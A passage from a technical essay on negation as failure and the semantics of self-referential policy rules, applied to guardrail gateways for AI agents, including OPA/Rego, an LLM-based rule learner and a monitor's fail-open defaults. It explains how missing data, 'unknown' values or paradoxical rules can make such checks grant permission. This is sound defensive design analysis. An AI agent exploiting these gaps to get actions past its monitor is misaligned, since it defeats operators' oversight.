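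The count of "not"s has to include those in the lower rules. Suppose a policy allows only cleared requests, and someone adds "cleared(r) if not flagged(r)" to save the reviewers time. The top rule still looks cautious, but permission now depends on the flag list through one "not", as in the first wording.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. The flag list contains 45 of these (90%) and no harmless requests. Reviewers have cleared 8,955 of the 9,950 harmless requests (90%) and no dangerous ones.

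| Wording | Requests allowed | Dangerous requests allowed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow if not flagged | 9,955 | 5 | 0 |
| Allow if cleared | 8,955 | 0 | 995 |
| Deny if not cleared, gateway blocks denied requests | 8,955 | 0 | 995 |
| Deny if not cleared, nothing acts on denials | 10,000 | 50 | 0 |

Both lists omit a tenth of what they should contain, but the omissions cause 5 wrong permissions under "allow if not flagged" and 995 wrong refusals under "allow if cleared". Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which rule is better, because it is higher for "allow if not flagged" (99.95%, against 90.05%), the only one of the two that lets dangerous requests through.

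The figure of 5 also assumes that the choice of dangerous requests doesn't depend on what is on the list. An attacker who finds a kind of request the list misses can send it a thousand times, and the 90% coverage then offers no protection against it.

"Allow if cleared" can also fail, because some entries may be false. If hurried reviewers wrongly cleared 5 of the 50 dangerous requests, the system would again wrongly allow 5.

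### Closing one predicate at a time

A designer can choose between a closed world and an open one separately for each predicate. Under *local closure*, also called the partial closed-world assumption, the checker treats a missing entry as false only for predicates the designer has declared complete. For every other predicate, a rule that requires a statement to be false applies only if the checker finds an explicit negation, which is a negative statement that someone has recorded or that the rules have derived.

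Some rule languages have a symbol for each kind of negation. Write "not p" for "the checker found no proof of p" and "¬p" for "p is false". The designer can then close the predicate "approved" with a rule of its own:

- ¬approved(x) if not approved(x).

The designer writes no such rule for "confidential". The policy "send(d) if requested(d) and ¬confidential(d)" then allows a document to be sent only if it is explicitly stated not to be confidential, so an unlabelled document isn't sent. Each closure is now a visible line in the policy that a reviewer can question or delete.

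To decide whether to close a predicate, it helps to ask who keeps the record, how fast new facts reach it, and who gains if an entry is missing. The table applies these questions to four predicates that an office agent might need.

| Predicate | Who keeps the record | How fast | Who gains from an omission | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved(payment) | The approval system, the only place where anyone can approve a payment | At once | Nobody; the payment waits | Close |
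| employee(person) | The personnel department | Within a day of joining | Nobody, if being an employee only adds access | Close |
| confidential(document) | Whoever wrote the document | Often never | Anyone who wants to send it out | Require an explicit "not confidential" |
| malicious(file) | The supplier of the virus scanner | Days after a new attack appears | The attacker | Require a completed scan of this file |

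Approvals are the easiest case because an approval doesn't exist until someone records it. A payment that nobody has approved in the system is not approved, whatever its sender believes. But danger and confidentiality exist whether or not anyone has recorded them, so their records can be out of date.

Who gains from a missing fact can change from rule to rule. A person missing from the employee directory is normally denied access. But under the rule "skip the insider-trading check if not employee(x)", the same person avoids the check, so the designer should require an explicit negation there. A closure can also cover only part of a predicate. For example, if personnel records are complete only for people who joined before yesterday, a missing entry shows only that the person had not joined before then.

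The objection to requiring explicit negations is that there would be too many of them. In the invented example, a full set of entries would include 9,950 statements that a request is not dangerous and only 50 that one is. That is a good reason to require them only where leaving one out would cause the system to permit something.

An explicit negation is also only as reliable as its source. Many scanners report "clean" when no known signature matches, so they have already applied negation as failure. The report still proves that a scan of this file took place, but it provides little evidence about an attack the supplier has never seen. With explicit negation, p and ¬p can both be on record, so the checker still needs the premise test.

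### Missing fields in Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used policy engine with a rule language called Rego. A program sends OPA a request as structured data, and OPA evaluates rules over it. According to OPA's *Policy Language*, a rule whose conditions don't hold is *undefined*, meaning it has no value. A reference to a missing field is also undefined. "Not" succeeds when the expression after it is false or undefined, so it doesn't distinguish a recorded "no" from a missing answer.

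Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* opens its documentation for "not" with a risky rule, `allow if { not input.user.external }`. The rule allows users who are not external, but it also allows any user whose record has no "external" field or has the field under a misspelt name.

Many Rego policies begin with `default allow := false`, but this does not stop a rule from granting permission by mistake when a field is missing. OPA uses the default only when every rule for `allow` is undefined, in which case the final answer becomes false instead of undefined. Here the missing field makes the condition succeed, so the rule sets `allow` to true and the default never applies.

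Three conditions that look almost interchangeable give different results, even with the default in place:

| Condition for allow | external is true | external is false | external is missing | external is the text "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `not input.user.external` | refuse | allow | allow | refuse |
| `input.user.external != true` | refuse | allow | refuse | allow |
| `input.user.external == false` | refuse | allow | refuse | refuse |

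A comparison with an undefined value is undefined, even "not equal", so the second condition fails for a user whose field is missing. It still holds if the field contains the text "yes", because that is not the same value as true. Only the last condition requires a recorded "false", so it is the nearest Rego equivalent of an explicit negation.

Defaults on intermediate rules don't solve the problem of missing data either. Take `blocked if input.ip in data.blocklist` and `allow if not blocked`. If the blocklist fails to load, `blocked` is undefined for every address and OPA allows them all. With `default blocked := false`, OPA still allows every address. With `default blocked := true`, it blocks every address even when the list loads, because `blocked` is also undefined for addresses that aren't on the list. The allow rule needs a separate check that the list exists. Adding `data.blocklist`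 on its own line is enough, though it doesn't show that the list is current.

Other parts of the language can also turn a failure into a permission:

- **Errors in built-in functions.** By default, a built-in function that fails returns undefined and evaluation continues. If a policy allows tokens that are "not expired" and a malformed token makes the expiry test fail, the token passes. Most ways of calling OPA have a strict setting that stops evaluation on such errors, but policies compiled to WebAssembly don't.
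- **Empty lists.** A condition that every item in a list must satisfy holds when the list is empty. "Allow if every scan came back clean" therefore allows a file with an empty list of scans.
- **Lost denials.** One of OPA's examples denies users outside certain locations and puts the username in the message. If the username is missing, the formatting function fails and the rule produces no denial, although the name had no bearing on the decision. OPA recommends a newer way of building messages that prints a placeholder instead. In a system that allows whatever no rule denies, the older form would let the user in.

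Rego prevents the Prolog error with variables by requiring each variable in a negated expression to also appear in a non-negated one. OPA rejects rules that break this requirement. `not` is also the right way to require a field. For example, `deny contains "missing email" if not input.email` catches an address that someone entered under `e_mail` instead of `email`.

Engines for the same language can differ on such cases. Microsoft maintains its own Rego interpreter, and in its tests "not" of an undefined value is true. Microsoft marks one test, in which the undefined value is inside a list, as incompatible with OPA. By contrast, HashiCorp's *Language* explains that in Sentinel, the company's policy language, almost any operation on an undefined value gives undefined again, and an undefined final result counts as false. The program that called Sentinel can detect when an undefined value caused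 a refusal, so it can report a missing field differently from a broken rule.

### "Unknown" in rules written by a language model

Missing values are also a problem when a language model writes the rules. VEPA, the guardrail that learns new rules from feedback, first uses a model to turn each agent action into a record with fixed fields, such as recipient and authorization. Nguyen and colleagues instruct this model to enter "unknown" wherever the event does not establish a value, and not to infer authorization or consent without positive evidence. Up to this point, VEPA makes an open-world assumption, meaning it does not treat missing facts as false.

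The rule language has two tests, "in" and "not_in", and each is always either true or false. It treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, so a rule that allows an action when the recipient's affiliation is not_in {external} also allows it when the affiliation is unknown. To exclude unknown affiliations, the rule must use not_in {external, unknown}.

The model that writes the rules is prompted not to treat "unknown" as evidence for any particular value. If a negative condition should apply only when the field is known, the model must explicitly exclude "unknown". It should also prefer conservative rules when there is little evidence.

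Adding "unknown" to a condition's excluded values is sound advice for rules that allow an action, but it can make rules that refuse one less cautious. Suppose a rule refuses an action when authorization is not_in {granted}. An unknown authorization triggers the refusal, which is the cautious result. If the model adds "unknown" to the excluded values, the rule no longer applies when authorization is unknown, and the action may go to the fallback instead. The prompt leaves the model to judge what each condition is for.

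No later step reliably catches a mistake. VEPA's verifier checks that a rule uses legal fields, operators and values, and that no allowing rule overlaps with a refusing one. A rule that doesn't account for "unknown" can pass both checks. VEPA also requires evidence before it activates a rule, but 13 supporting cases with no counterexample are enough. If the affiliation was known in all 13, they provide no evidence about what happens when it is missing. Nguyen and colleagues note that an operator can set a stricter threshold for allowing rules, though their experiments used the same threshold for allowing and refusing rules.

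The experiments support the system as a whole. They measure F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, averaged over the two verdicts. On events that its rules covered, VEPA's final scores were 0.81 on one safety benchmark and 0.76 on another, 0.02 and 0.09 above the best competitor. On a mixture of three benchmarks it scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for a guardrail that stores its lessons in ordinary language. In a test that counted every abstention as an error, removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13 and removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03.

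No experiment removed the instruction about "unknown", so these results don't show whether the model followed it or how much it helped. F1 averaged in this way also gives wrong permissions and wrong refusals equal weight, so a model can score well while still granting several permissions based on missing information. A direct test would replay the same events with known fields changed to "unknown" and count the refusals that become permissions.

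## Giving a value to rules that refer to themselves

Deciding which records are complete settles many claims, but not whether the two-rule policy allows request r1. Nobody has recorded an audit of r1, so if the audit log is complete, audited(r1) is false. Rule 1 then allows r1 if it is not on hold, and Rule 2 puts r1 on hold if it is allowed. So r1 is allowed exactly when it is not allowed, even though no fact is missing.

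Logicians have developed several methods for evaluating rules that refer to themselves. The methods give the same answers for rules that aren't circular, but for circular rules their answers range from "false" to "every claim is true". An operator therefore needs to know which method an engine uses.

### Three circular patterns

Three very small policies are enough to show the differences:

- **The liar:** p if not p. The name comes from the sentence "this sentence is false".
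- **The truth-teller:** p if p. It corresponds to "this sentence is true".
- **The even loop:** a if not b; b if not a.

The two-rule policy contains the liar paradox, which few people would write in one line. For r1, allow depends on "not hold" and hold depends on allow, so the loop from allow(r1) back to itself contains one "not". A loop with an odd number of "not"s is an *odd loop*.

The truth-teller appears when a source vouches for itself. Suppose a policy has the rule "trusted(x) if vouches(y, x) and trusted(y)", and source s has vouched for itself. Then s is trusted if s is trusted. Two sources that vouch for each other form the same pattern with one more step.

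An even loop can arise when two departments each write a default, one "release(d) if not embargo(d)" and the other "embargo(d) if not release(d)". Each rule applies only if the other does not, and the policy does not rank them.

### Five ways to evaluate them

Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, searches backwards from the question. To prove p from "p if not p", it has to show that a search for p fails, so it starts another search for p, and this repeats forever. The same happens for the other two patterns.

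Clark's completion turns the rules into equivalences. The liar becomes p ↔ ¬p, which is a contradiction, so every claim follows from it.

In 1988, Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, proposed guessing the whole answer and checking whether it reproduces itself:

1. Guess a set M of true claims and treat every other claim as false.
2. Delete each rule that has a condition "not B" where B is in M.
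3. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, since M satisfies them.
4. Derive everything that follows from what is left.

If the result is M, then M is a *stable model*. The liar has no stable model, because guessing that p is false turns its rule into the fact p, and guessing that p is true deletes the rule, which leaves nothing to make p true. The even loop has two stable models, {a} and {b}. The guess {a} deletes the rule for b and turns the rule for a into a fact, so the result is again {a}. The same reasoning applies to {b}.

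The logician Melvin Fitting proposed the *Kripke-Kleene* reading in 1985. It starts with every claim undefined. A claim becomes true when some rule for it has only true conditions, and false when every rule for it has a false condition or when it has no rules. The negation of an undefined claim is undefined. The checker keeps updating claims in this way until nothing changes, and some claims may stay undefined.

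*The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (1991), by Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf, goes further by also making a group of claims false if the claims have no support except each other. More exactly, a group is *unfounded* if every rule for a member either has a condition already known to fail or requires a member of the group, possibly the same one, to be true.

| Reading | Liar: p if not p | Truth-teller: p if p | Even loop: a if not b, b if not a |
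|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog's search | No answer, because the search for p starts another search for p | No answer, for the same reason | No answer, because the searches for a and b keep starting each other |
| Clark's completion | Contradiction, so every claim follows | Open, because p ↔ p holds either way | Exactly one of a and b is true, but not which |
| Stable models | No model, because each guess yields its opposite | False, because nothing derives p without assuming it | Two models, {a} and {b} |
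| Kripke-Kleene | Undefined, because p has no value until "not p" has one | Undefined, because p has no value until p has one | Undefined, because neither claim gets a value first |
| Well-founded | Undefined, because the circle runs through "not" and so p is not unfounded | False, because p is unfounded | Undefined, because both circles run through "not" |

In *Epistemic Foundation of Stable Model Semantics*, Loyer and Straccia attribute the differences among the last three readings to how much falsehood each takes from the closed-world assumption. Kripke-Kleene takes the least, assuming falsehood only for claims that no rule could ever conclude. The other two also assume it for claims that support only each other.

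The Kripke-Kleene value "undefined" roughly corresponds to a Prolog query that runs forever. *Truth versus Information in Logic Programming* (Naish and Søndergaard, 2013) associates this third value with non-termination. The match isn't exact, because Prolog tries conditions in the order they appear. Rule 2 lists allow(r) before "not audited(r)", so when Prolog is asked about r2, it goes from allow(r2) to hold(r2) and back to allow(r2) without ever reaching the audit record, and never answers. If the two conditions are swapped, Prolog finds the audit at once and allows r2. The Kripke-Kleene reading allows r2 with either order.

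### Should a self-supporting claim be false?

The truth-teller is the one pattern where Kripke-Kleene and the well-founded semantics disagree, and this affects real policies. Suppose the policy about sources also includes the rule "restrict(x) if not trusted(x)". Under the well-founded semantics, the source that vouches only for itself is untrusted and gets restricted. Under Kripke-Kleene, whether it is trusted and whether it is restricted are both undefined, so the restriction doesn't take effect unless another program imposes it.

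Fitting (1994), in *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood*, suggests that it is reasonable to call the truth-teller false because, although it isn't contradictory, the only evidence for it is itself. Fitting presents this as a plausible position without defending it as the correct one, and points out that the same mathematics works for someone who prefers truth.

*Graph-based Interpretation of Normal Logic Programs* (Li, Salazar and Gupta, 2021) describes a *co-stable* reading, under which a truth-teller has two models, one with p true and one with p false. Its example is two friends, each of whom will drink wine if the other does. Both drinking and neither drinking are sensible outcomes, but stable models allow only the second. For the source that vouches for itself, however, one of the two models contains trusted(s), and a program that acted on that model would trust any source that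 claimed to be trustworthy.

Assigning false is cautious for "trusted" but not for every predicate. For example, if two accounts are linked only to each other, the well-founded semantics also makes "flagged" false for both, which is safe only if the list of flagged accounts is complete.

### Solving the two-rule policy

Van Gelder published a practical procedure for the well-founded semantics in *The Alternating Fixpoint of Logic Programs with Negation* (1989). The textbook chapter *Negation in Datalog* describes it as a series of rounds. Before the first round, the checker treats every claim as false, including the recorded facts. In each round, it uses the previous round's results to decide every "not", then derives whatever follows from the facts and rules.

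The first round lets every "not" succeed, so it derives too much. The second round evaluates each "not" against those results, so too many of them fail and it derives too little. The rounds continue to alternate, but the overestimates shrink and the underestimates grow until both stop changing. A claim is true if the final underestimate contains it, false if the final overestimate omits it, and undefined otherwise.

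The facts are requested(r1), requested(r2) and audited(r2). Every round derives them, so the table lists only the other claims.

| Round | Claims derived | Why | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allow(r1), hold(r1), allow(r2), hold(r2) | Every "not" succeeds, even "not audited(r2)" | Too many |
| 2 | None | Round 1 put both requests on hold, so Rule 1 fails for both | Too few |
| 3 | allow(r1), hold(r1), allow(r2) | Round 2 put nothing on hold, so Rule 1 allows both; r2's audit now stops Rule 2 | Too many |
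| 4 | allow(r2) | Round 3 put only r1 on hold | Too few |
| 5 | Same as round 3 | Round 4 put nothing on hold | Too many |
| 6 | Same as round 4 | Round 5 put only r1 on hold | Too few |

Both estimates have now stopped changing. The underestimate contains allow(r2), so r2 may run. Neither estimate contains hold(r2), so hold(r2) is false. The overestimate contains allow(r1) and hold(r1) but the underestimate doesn't, so both claims are undefined. No round derives audited(r1), so it is false.

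If an auditor records audited(r1), the checker derives the same claims as before in the first two rounds. In round 3, Rule 2 fails for both requests, and the checker derives only allow(r1) and allow(r2). It derives the same two claims in round 4, so nothing is undefined and both requests may run.

An operator might instead enter allow(r1) as a fact. This also removes the paradox, but Rule 2 then derives hold(r1), so r1 is both allowed and on hold. A gateway that checks only for "allow" would run a request that the policy was meant to stop.

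Requests r1 and r2 have the same loop in their rules, but r2 has a definite value in the audit record. This also makes r2 an exception to a rule of thumb from Li and colleagues, who write that the well-founded semantics makes any claim in an odd or even loop unknown. A tool that finds loops by reading the rules can warn that a claim might be undefined, but whether it is undefined depends on that day's facts.

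### How far one paradox spreads

Under stable models, r1 causes r2 to lose its verdict too. A guess that puts r1 on hold deletes Rule 1 for r1, which leaves nothing to support the hold. If the guess doesn't put r1 on hold, the rules derive a hold. A guess is a stable model only if it is correct about every claim, so the whole policy has no stable model, whatever the guess about r2. Any other requests in the same rule set, even a thousand audited ones, would also lose their verdicts.

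The outcome depends on how the system turns models into decisions. Many systems reason *cautiously*: they accept a claim if every stable model contains it. When no model exists, every claim trivially meets that condition, so the system accepts allow(r1), hold(r1), and even allow(r3) for a request that nobody has made. A system that reasons *bravely* accepts a claim if at least one model contains it, so with no model it accepts nothing. In either case, anyone who can submit an unaudited request controls the decision on all the others.

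Clark's completion has the same problem as cautious reasoning, because r1 makes the completed policy contradictory. As with a solver given contradictory premises, the defence is to check that at least one model exists before accepting anything. This check stops the false approvals but does not restore r2's verdict. Evaluating each request in a separate run would restore it, provided that the policy has no rules that compare requests, such as a daily spending limit.

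The well-founded semantics leaves r1 undefined and still allows r2. *Negation in Datalog* gives an example where leaving some values undefined and settling others is the right result. Two players take turns moving a piece along arrows, and a player who cannot move loses. The rule is "win(x) if moves(x, y) and not win(y)", and the arrows run from b to c, c to a, a to b, a to d, d to e, d to f, and f to g. A player at d can win by moving to e, where the opponent is stuck, and a player at f can win by moving to g. At a, b and c, either player can avoid losing by moving around the cycle forever. The well-founded semantics makes d and f wins and e and g losses, and it leaves a, b and c undefined, which matches a draw.

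The same game has no stable model, because the loop through a, b and c contains three "not"s. A player at d would lose a certain win because of positions that don't affect the outcome there. Gelfond and Lifschitz acknowledge that their reading of such a game assumes a board without loops.

The undefined values stay confined to r1 only as long as nothing else depends on r1. Suppose someone adds the rule "busy if hold(r)" and changes Rule 1 so that it also requires "not busy". The undefined hold(r1) makes "busy" undefined, which makes allow(r2) undefined too. An operator who relies on the well-founded semantics to contain a paradox should look for such shared conditions.

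### What the well-founded semantics gives up

The well-founded semantics contains the damage, but it cannot reason by cases. For example, we can add the rules "log(d) if release(d)" and "log(d) if embargo(d)" to the release and embargo rules. Then release(d) is true in one stable model and embargo(d) is true in the other, so log(d) is true in both and cautious reasoning derives it. The well-founded semantics leaves release(d) and embargo(d) undefined, so log(d) is undefined too, although the document should be logged either way.

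Stable models pose a different risk with the same rules. A program that acts on a single model from a solver may release the document or embargo it, depending on which model the solver finds first. Cautious reasoning avoids this, since neither decision holds in both models.

Policy authors also use odd loops on purpose. In answer set programming, which uses stable models to solve search problems, an author can write a *constraint* such as "no request may both run and be on hold". As Amendola, Dodaro and Ricca (2019) explain in *Better Paracoherent Answer Sets with Less Resources*, a constraint is shorthand for a liar rule with conditions: "bad if allow(r) and hold(r) and not bad", where "bad" occurs nowhere else. Any guess that breaks the constraint triggers this rule and fails to reproduce itself, so the solver discards it. Under the well-founded semantics, the same rule makes "bad" undefined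 and leaves the forbidden combination in place. An author who moves a policy between engines could lose a prohibition this way without an error message.

Deciding whether a finite set of ground rules has a stable model is NP-complete, and the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. The alternating fixpoint takes at most quadratic time in the size of the rules after the checker has replaced the variables with items. This predictable running time is a strong reason to prefer the alternating fixpoint for a gateway that must answer every tool call.

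If the rules contain no circle through "not", stable models and the well-founded semantics agree, and every claim is true or false. They also agree on any policy where the well-founded semantics leaves no claim undefined, because its answer is then the only stable model.

### Paracoherent answer sets

Some logicians have tried to repair stable models instead of replacing them. A *paracoherent* answer set may contain claims that are "believed true" even though no rule derives them. When a claim is believed true, its negation fails, which is enough to break an odd loop. For the liar, p is believed true, so "not p" fails and the rule derives nothing.

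Without a limit, a model could include arbitrary beliefs. The definition therefore limits the *gap*, the set of claims that are believed but not derived in a model. It excludes any model whose gap strictly contains the gap of another model. If the policy has stable models, their gaps are empty, so the repair changes nothing, and constraints and reasoning by cases work as before.

The two-rule policy has two smallest repairs:

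- Believe hold(r1). Rule 1 then fails for r1, and r1 does not run.
- Believe audited(r1). Rule 2 then fails for r1, nothing puts it on hold, and Rule 1 allows it.

Each gap contains one claim and neither gap contains the other, so *semi-equilibrium*, a common version of the method, accepts both repairs. The second repair is alarming in a safety system because it allows r1 based on an audit that nobody recorded and no rule could derive.

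Amendola and colleagues find the same fault in a similar program and remove it with a refined version, *split* semi-equilibrium, which evaluates claims in order of dependency. It evaluates audited(r1) first and makes it permanently false because no fact or rule supports it. Only the belief in hold(r1) remains, so r2 runs and r1 doesn't, and hold(r1) is marked as the claim that had to be assumed. Cautious reasoning over both plain models would also withhold permission from r1, but a program that takes the first model it finds could grant it.

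The method takes a lot of computation. If rules may have alternative conclusions ("p or q"), deciding whether a claim holds in every paracoherent answer set is complete for the complexity class Π₃ᵖ. As far as anyone knows, that is harder than deciding whether it holds in every ordinary stable model, which is itself harder than an NP-complete problem.

*On the Computation of Paracoherent Answer Sets* (Amendola, Dodaro and colleagues, 2017) tests five algorithms on 157 instances from solver competitions, asking for only one paracoherent answer set each time. Within the time limit, the best algorithm finished 78 instances for semi-stable models, an older version of the method, but only 18 for semi-equilibrium models. The simplest algorithm, which lists every candidate, finished none. Part of the difficulty is that the method first rewrites the rules into a larger set. In one group of diagnosis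 problems, this raised the average from about 654,000 rules to 2.5 million.

A company's access policy may have a few hundred rules, so these failures do not show that the method would be too slow there. In 2019, Amendola and colleagues found a way to compute a split model with a single call to an ordinary solver, using less time and memory than earlier methods for plain semi-equilibrium models. One model is enough for debugging, since the believed claim shows where the circle breaks, but a system would have to consider all the models to decide live requests cautiously.

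### "This claim cannot be proved"

Gödel's sentence G is true exactly when the formal system F has no proof of it. If F is consistent, it has no proof of G, so G is true. Arithmetic can contain such a sentence because being true and being provable in F are different properties.

A closed world counts every claim without a proof as false, so no claim can be true but unprovable. "This claim cannot be proved" then amounts to "this claim is false", which is the liar sentence. In a rule language, "not" already means "cannot be proved", so the natural way to write the sentence is `g if not g`.

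Whether a paradox arises depends on which system "proved" refers to. Suppose an engineer notices that F cannot prove G and adds the negation of G to F as a closed-world conclusion. This creates no paradox, because G is still about proofs in the original F. The enlarged system is consistent, but it falsely asserts that F contains a proof of G. The paradox appears only if "proved" refers to the enlarged system, including the closed-world assumption. Inside a set of rules, "not" works this way.

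Negation as failure avoids the engineer's mistake because it concludes "not G" only if the search for a proof of G ends without finding one. G has no proof in F, and F has infinitely many proofs to check, so the search never ends and G stays undetermined. Code that treats a time-out as a failed search would report G as false, even though it is true.

When a checker for finite rules computes the alternating fixpoint of the liar rule, "g if not g", it stops after a few rounds and returns "undefined". The system should log this result separately from a time-out, because allowing more time may resolve a time-out but will never change the "undefined" result.

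The truth-teller also behaves differently in arithmetic. "This claim can be proved" is provable in F, by a theorem of Martin Löb, while the rule "p if p" proves nothing.

### Kripke's theory of truth

The idea of leaving some circular claims without a value comes from philosophy. In 1975, Saul Kripke published a theory of truth for languages that contain their own word "true". The prevailing view, which came from Alfred Tarski, was that no consistent language of ordinary strength could contain such a word. Tarski had divided language into levels, and each level could describe only sentences from lower levels as true.

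Kripke used one language and defined the word "true" in stages. At first, the word is undefined for every sentence. "Snow is white" doesn't contain the word, so it gets its value from the color of snow. At the next stage, "'Snow is white' is true" gets a value, then sentences about that sentence, and so on. A sentence is *grounded* if it gets a value at some stage. The liar and the truth-teller never get one, because each would need its own value first.

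Fitting states the process as an operation on assignments of values. Let v assign a value to each statement of the form T(X), meaning "X is true", and let v(X) be the value that the sentence X then has. The operation Φ produces a revised assignment:

Φ(v)(T(X)) = v(X)

A *fixed point* is an assignment that Φ leaves unchanged, so X and "X is true" always have the same value. At least one exists because Φ is monotone, meaning that if v₂ keeps every definite value in v₁, then Φ(v₂) keeps every definite value in Φ(v₁). If we start with everything undefined and apply Φ repeatedly, each step can only add values, and the process ends at the smallest fixed point. Fitting's Kripke-Kleene reading of rules works the same way, with rules in place of the word "true".

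Other fixed points distinguish the liar from the truth-teller. The liar is neither plainly true nor plainly false in any of them, while the truth-teller is true in some, false in some and undefined in others. Both are undefined in the smallest fixed point, the liar because no definite value fits it and the truth-teller because any value does. Fitting's 1994 paper brought the methods of stable models back to philosophy and used them to pick out the fixed points in which the truth-teller is false.

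Kripke also showed that a paradox can depend on ordinary facts. Suppose Jones's only statement about the Watergate scandal is that most of Nixon's statements about it are false, and Nixon states that everything Jones says about it is true. If most of Nixon's other statements about it were false, Jones is right. If exactly half of them were false, each of the two statements is true only if it is false. Nobody could tell from the wording alone whether the statements form a paradox. Likewise, whether request r1's rules form a paradox depends on an entry in the audit log.

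### The revenge objection

Critics of Kripke's approach point to the sentence "This claim is false or undefined." If it is true, then it is false or undefined. If it is false or undefined, then what it says is correct, so it is true. None of the three values fits. Philosophers call this *revenge* because the third value, which resolved the old paradox, creates a new one.

Suppose U(p) is true when p is undefined and false otherwise. When p goes from undefined to true, U(p) goes from true to false. Because defining p can reverse the value of U(p), the argument that a fixed point exists no longer works. The rule "p if U(p) or not p" has no fixed point. The well-founded semantics avoids this problem because its "not" leaves an undefined claim undefined, and its rule language cannot express U.

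An operator can bring the problem back with an innocent-looking rule. Suppose the rule language can refer to the checker's verdicts, and someone who wants the policy to fail open adds this rule to the two-rule policy:

- allow(r) if undetermined(allow(r)).

If the verdict on allow(r1) is "undetermined", the new rule proves allow(r1), so the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is "proved", the new rule doesn't apply, r1 is on hold, and nothing supports the proof. If the verdict is "refuted", r1 is not on hold and Rule 1 proves allow(r1). A fail-closed rule written the same way is no safer. With "deny(r) if undetermined(allow(r))" and a Rule 1 that also requires "not deny(r)", an undetermined verdict leads to a denial, which refutes allow(r1). The verdict is then no longer undetermined, so the reason for the denial is gone.

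Kripke replied by accepting a limit on the language. The word "undefined", in the sense the objection needs, belongs to a richer language used to discuss the first. In a safety system, this means keeping the default out of the rules. In FORGE, the monitor applies the operator's default after evaluation, and the default never feeds back into the derivation. Critics object that this separation restores part of Tarski's levels. That is a serious drawback for philosophers who wanted a theory of the whole of English, but a minor one for engineers, who routinely have a second program read the first one's verdicts.

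The philosopher Hartry Field proposes a graded notion of determinate truth instead of a single word for "undefined". A sentence may fail to be determinately true, or fail to be determinately determinately true, and so on, and no single grade covers every defective sentence. A system could imitate this with numbered verdicts, where rules at level 2 may use "undetermined at level 1" but not "undetermined at level 2". This allows more freedom than a single default outside the rules, but the operator never gets one predicate for every claim the system fails to decide.

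Charles Parsons and Tyler Burge attribute the liar paradox to a change of context. When someone concludes that the liar sentence is undefined and therefore true, "true" has a wider range in the conclusion than it had in the sentence. A time stamp has much the same effect in software. "The checker returned no verdict on r1 at 10:00" is an ordinary record by 10:01, and a rule may safely use it. A rule that retries or escalates old cases needs only such records. Retries can still go on forever, so the number of attempts needs a limit.

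Graham Priest accepts that some sentences are both true and false, and changes the logic so that a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Fitting also observes that the liar sentence can just as well have both values as neither, and uses a four-valued logic that includes "both". A checker built on this idea would report that r1 is both allowed and not allowed, without affecting r2's verdict. The gateway would still have to decide what to do with a request that has both verdicts. One option is to use FORGE's order of checks, which puts denial first.

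Some systems can announce their verdicts without facing revenge. Suppose a user asks a checker to verify the statement "The checker will not return 'proved' for this statement." A sound checker cannot return "proved", because the statement would then be false. It returns "undetermined", and anyone who reads that result can see that the statement is true. Like Gödel's sentence, the statement is true but the checker fails to prove it, which is not a contradiction. A contradiction would arise if the checker had to treat its own "undetermined" as a fact in the same derivation. A designer can therefore let a system report its verdicts as long as the rules that produce a verdict cannot take that verdict as input.

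## Keeping self-reference out, or detecting it before evaluation

A designer can avoid undefined verdicts by having the system reject any rule set that might produce them. The system does this when the operator loads the policy, before any request arrives, so someone who can edit the rules sees the rejection. The usual test checks only the rules, not the recorded facts.

### The dependency graph

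A *dependency graph* shows which predicates depend on which others. Apt, Blair and Walker, in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge*, use it to test whether a policy is *stratified*, meaning that no circle of dependencies passes through a "not". The test has four steps:

1. Draw one node for each predicate.
2. For each rule, draw an edge from the predicate in its conclusion to each predicate in its conditions. Mark the edge negative if the condition has a "not", and positive otherwise.
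3. Find the *strongly connected components*, the largest groups in which every predicate leads to every other along the edges.
4. Look for a negative edge with both ends in the same component. If there is one, refuse the policy. If there is none, number the components so that each depends only on lower ones. The numbers are the layers.

A negative edge inside a component lies on a circle, because the component also contains a path back. The numbering in step 4 always works, because two components that each led to the other would be a single component. ExDatalog, a library for the rule language Datalog, implements these steps with Robert Tarjan's algorithm for finding components, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

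The two-rule policy allows a request that is not on hold and puts an allowed request on hold if it has no audit. Its graph has four edges:

- allow → requested, positive
- allow → hold, negative
- hold → allow, positive
- hold → audited, negative

Allow and hold form one component, and the negative edge from allow to hold lies inside it, so the test rejects the policy. The negative edge from hold to audited is acceptable because no path leads from audited back to hold.

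The stratification test rejects any circle that contains a "not", however many it contains, so it also rejects the even loop between "release" and "embargo". It accepts any self-reference that doesn't pass through a "not", including FORGE's definition of "Tainted" and the source that vouches for itself.

### What the layers guarantee

The two-rule policy would pass the test if Rule 2 were changed to `hold(r) if requested(r) and not audited(r)`. `requested` and `audited` would then form the lowest layer, with `hold` above them and `allow` at the top. The checker first reads the recorded facts. It then derives `hold(r1)`, because r1 has no audit, and finally `allow(r2)`, because r2 is not on hold. Every claim is now true or false, and the result is probably what the two departments wanted.

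A policy can have more than one valid layering. Here "requested" could share a layer with "hold", because "hold" uses it without a "not". Apt and colleagues proved that the choice of layering does not change the result. They also proved that Clark's completion of a stratified policy is consistent, so the liar rule's contradiction cannot arise.

Fitting and Ben-Jacob proved in *Stratified, Weak Stratified, and Three-valued Semantics* that the layered evaluation of a stratified policy agrees with the Kripke-Kleene reading on every claim that Kripke-Kleene makes true or false. The layered evaluation also settles claims that Kripke-Kleene leaves undefined, such as the truth-teller, which it makes false.

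### Harmless policies that fail the test

The test rejects the original two-rule policy even when every request has an audit and no paradox can occur. A finer test uses *ground instances*, which are copies of each rule with specific items substituted for the variables. Its graph has one node for each statement, such as allow(r2), instead of one for each predicate.

Because r2 has an audit, its instance of Rule 2 can never apply, so the checker can discard it. Without that instance, no edge leads from hold(r2) back to allow(r2), and the circle disappears. The circle remains for r1, because both of its instances remain. The finer test therefore finds a conflict only at r1, while the test on predicates rejects the rules for every request.

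Some useful rules always fail the test on predicates. Suppose that administrators can revoke each other's orders:

- revoked(x) if revokes(y, x) and not revoked(y).

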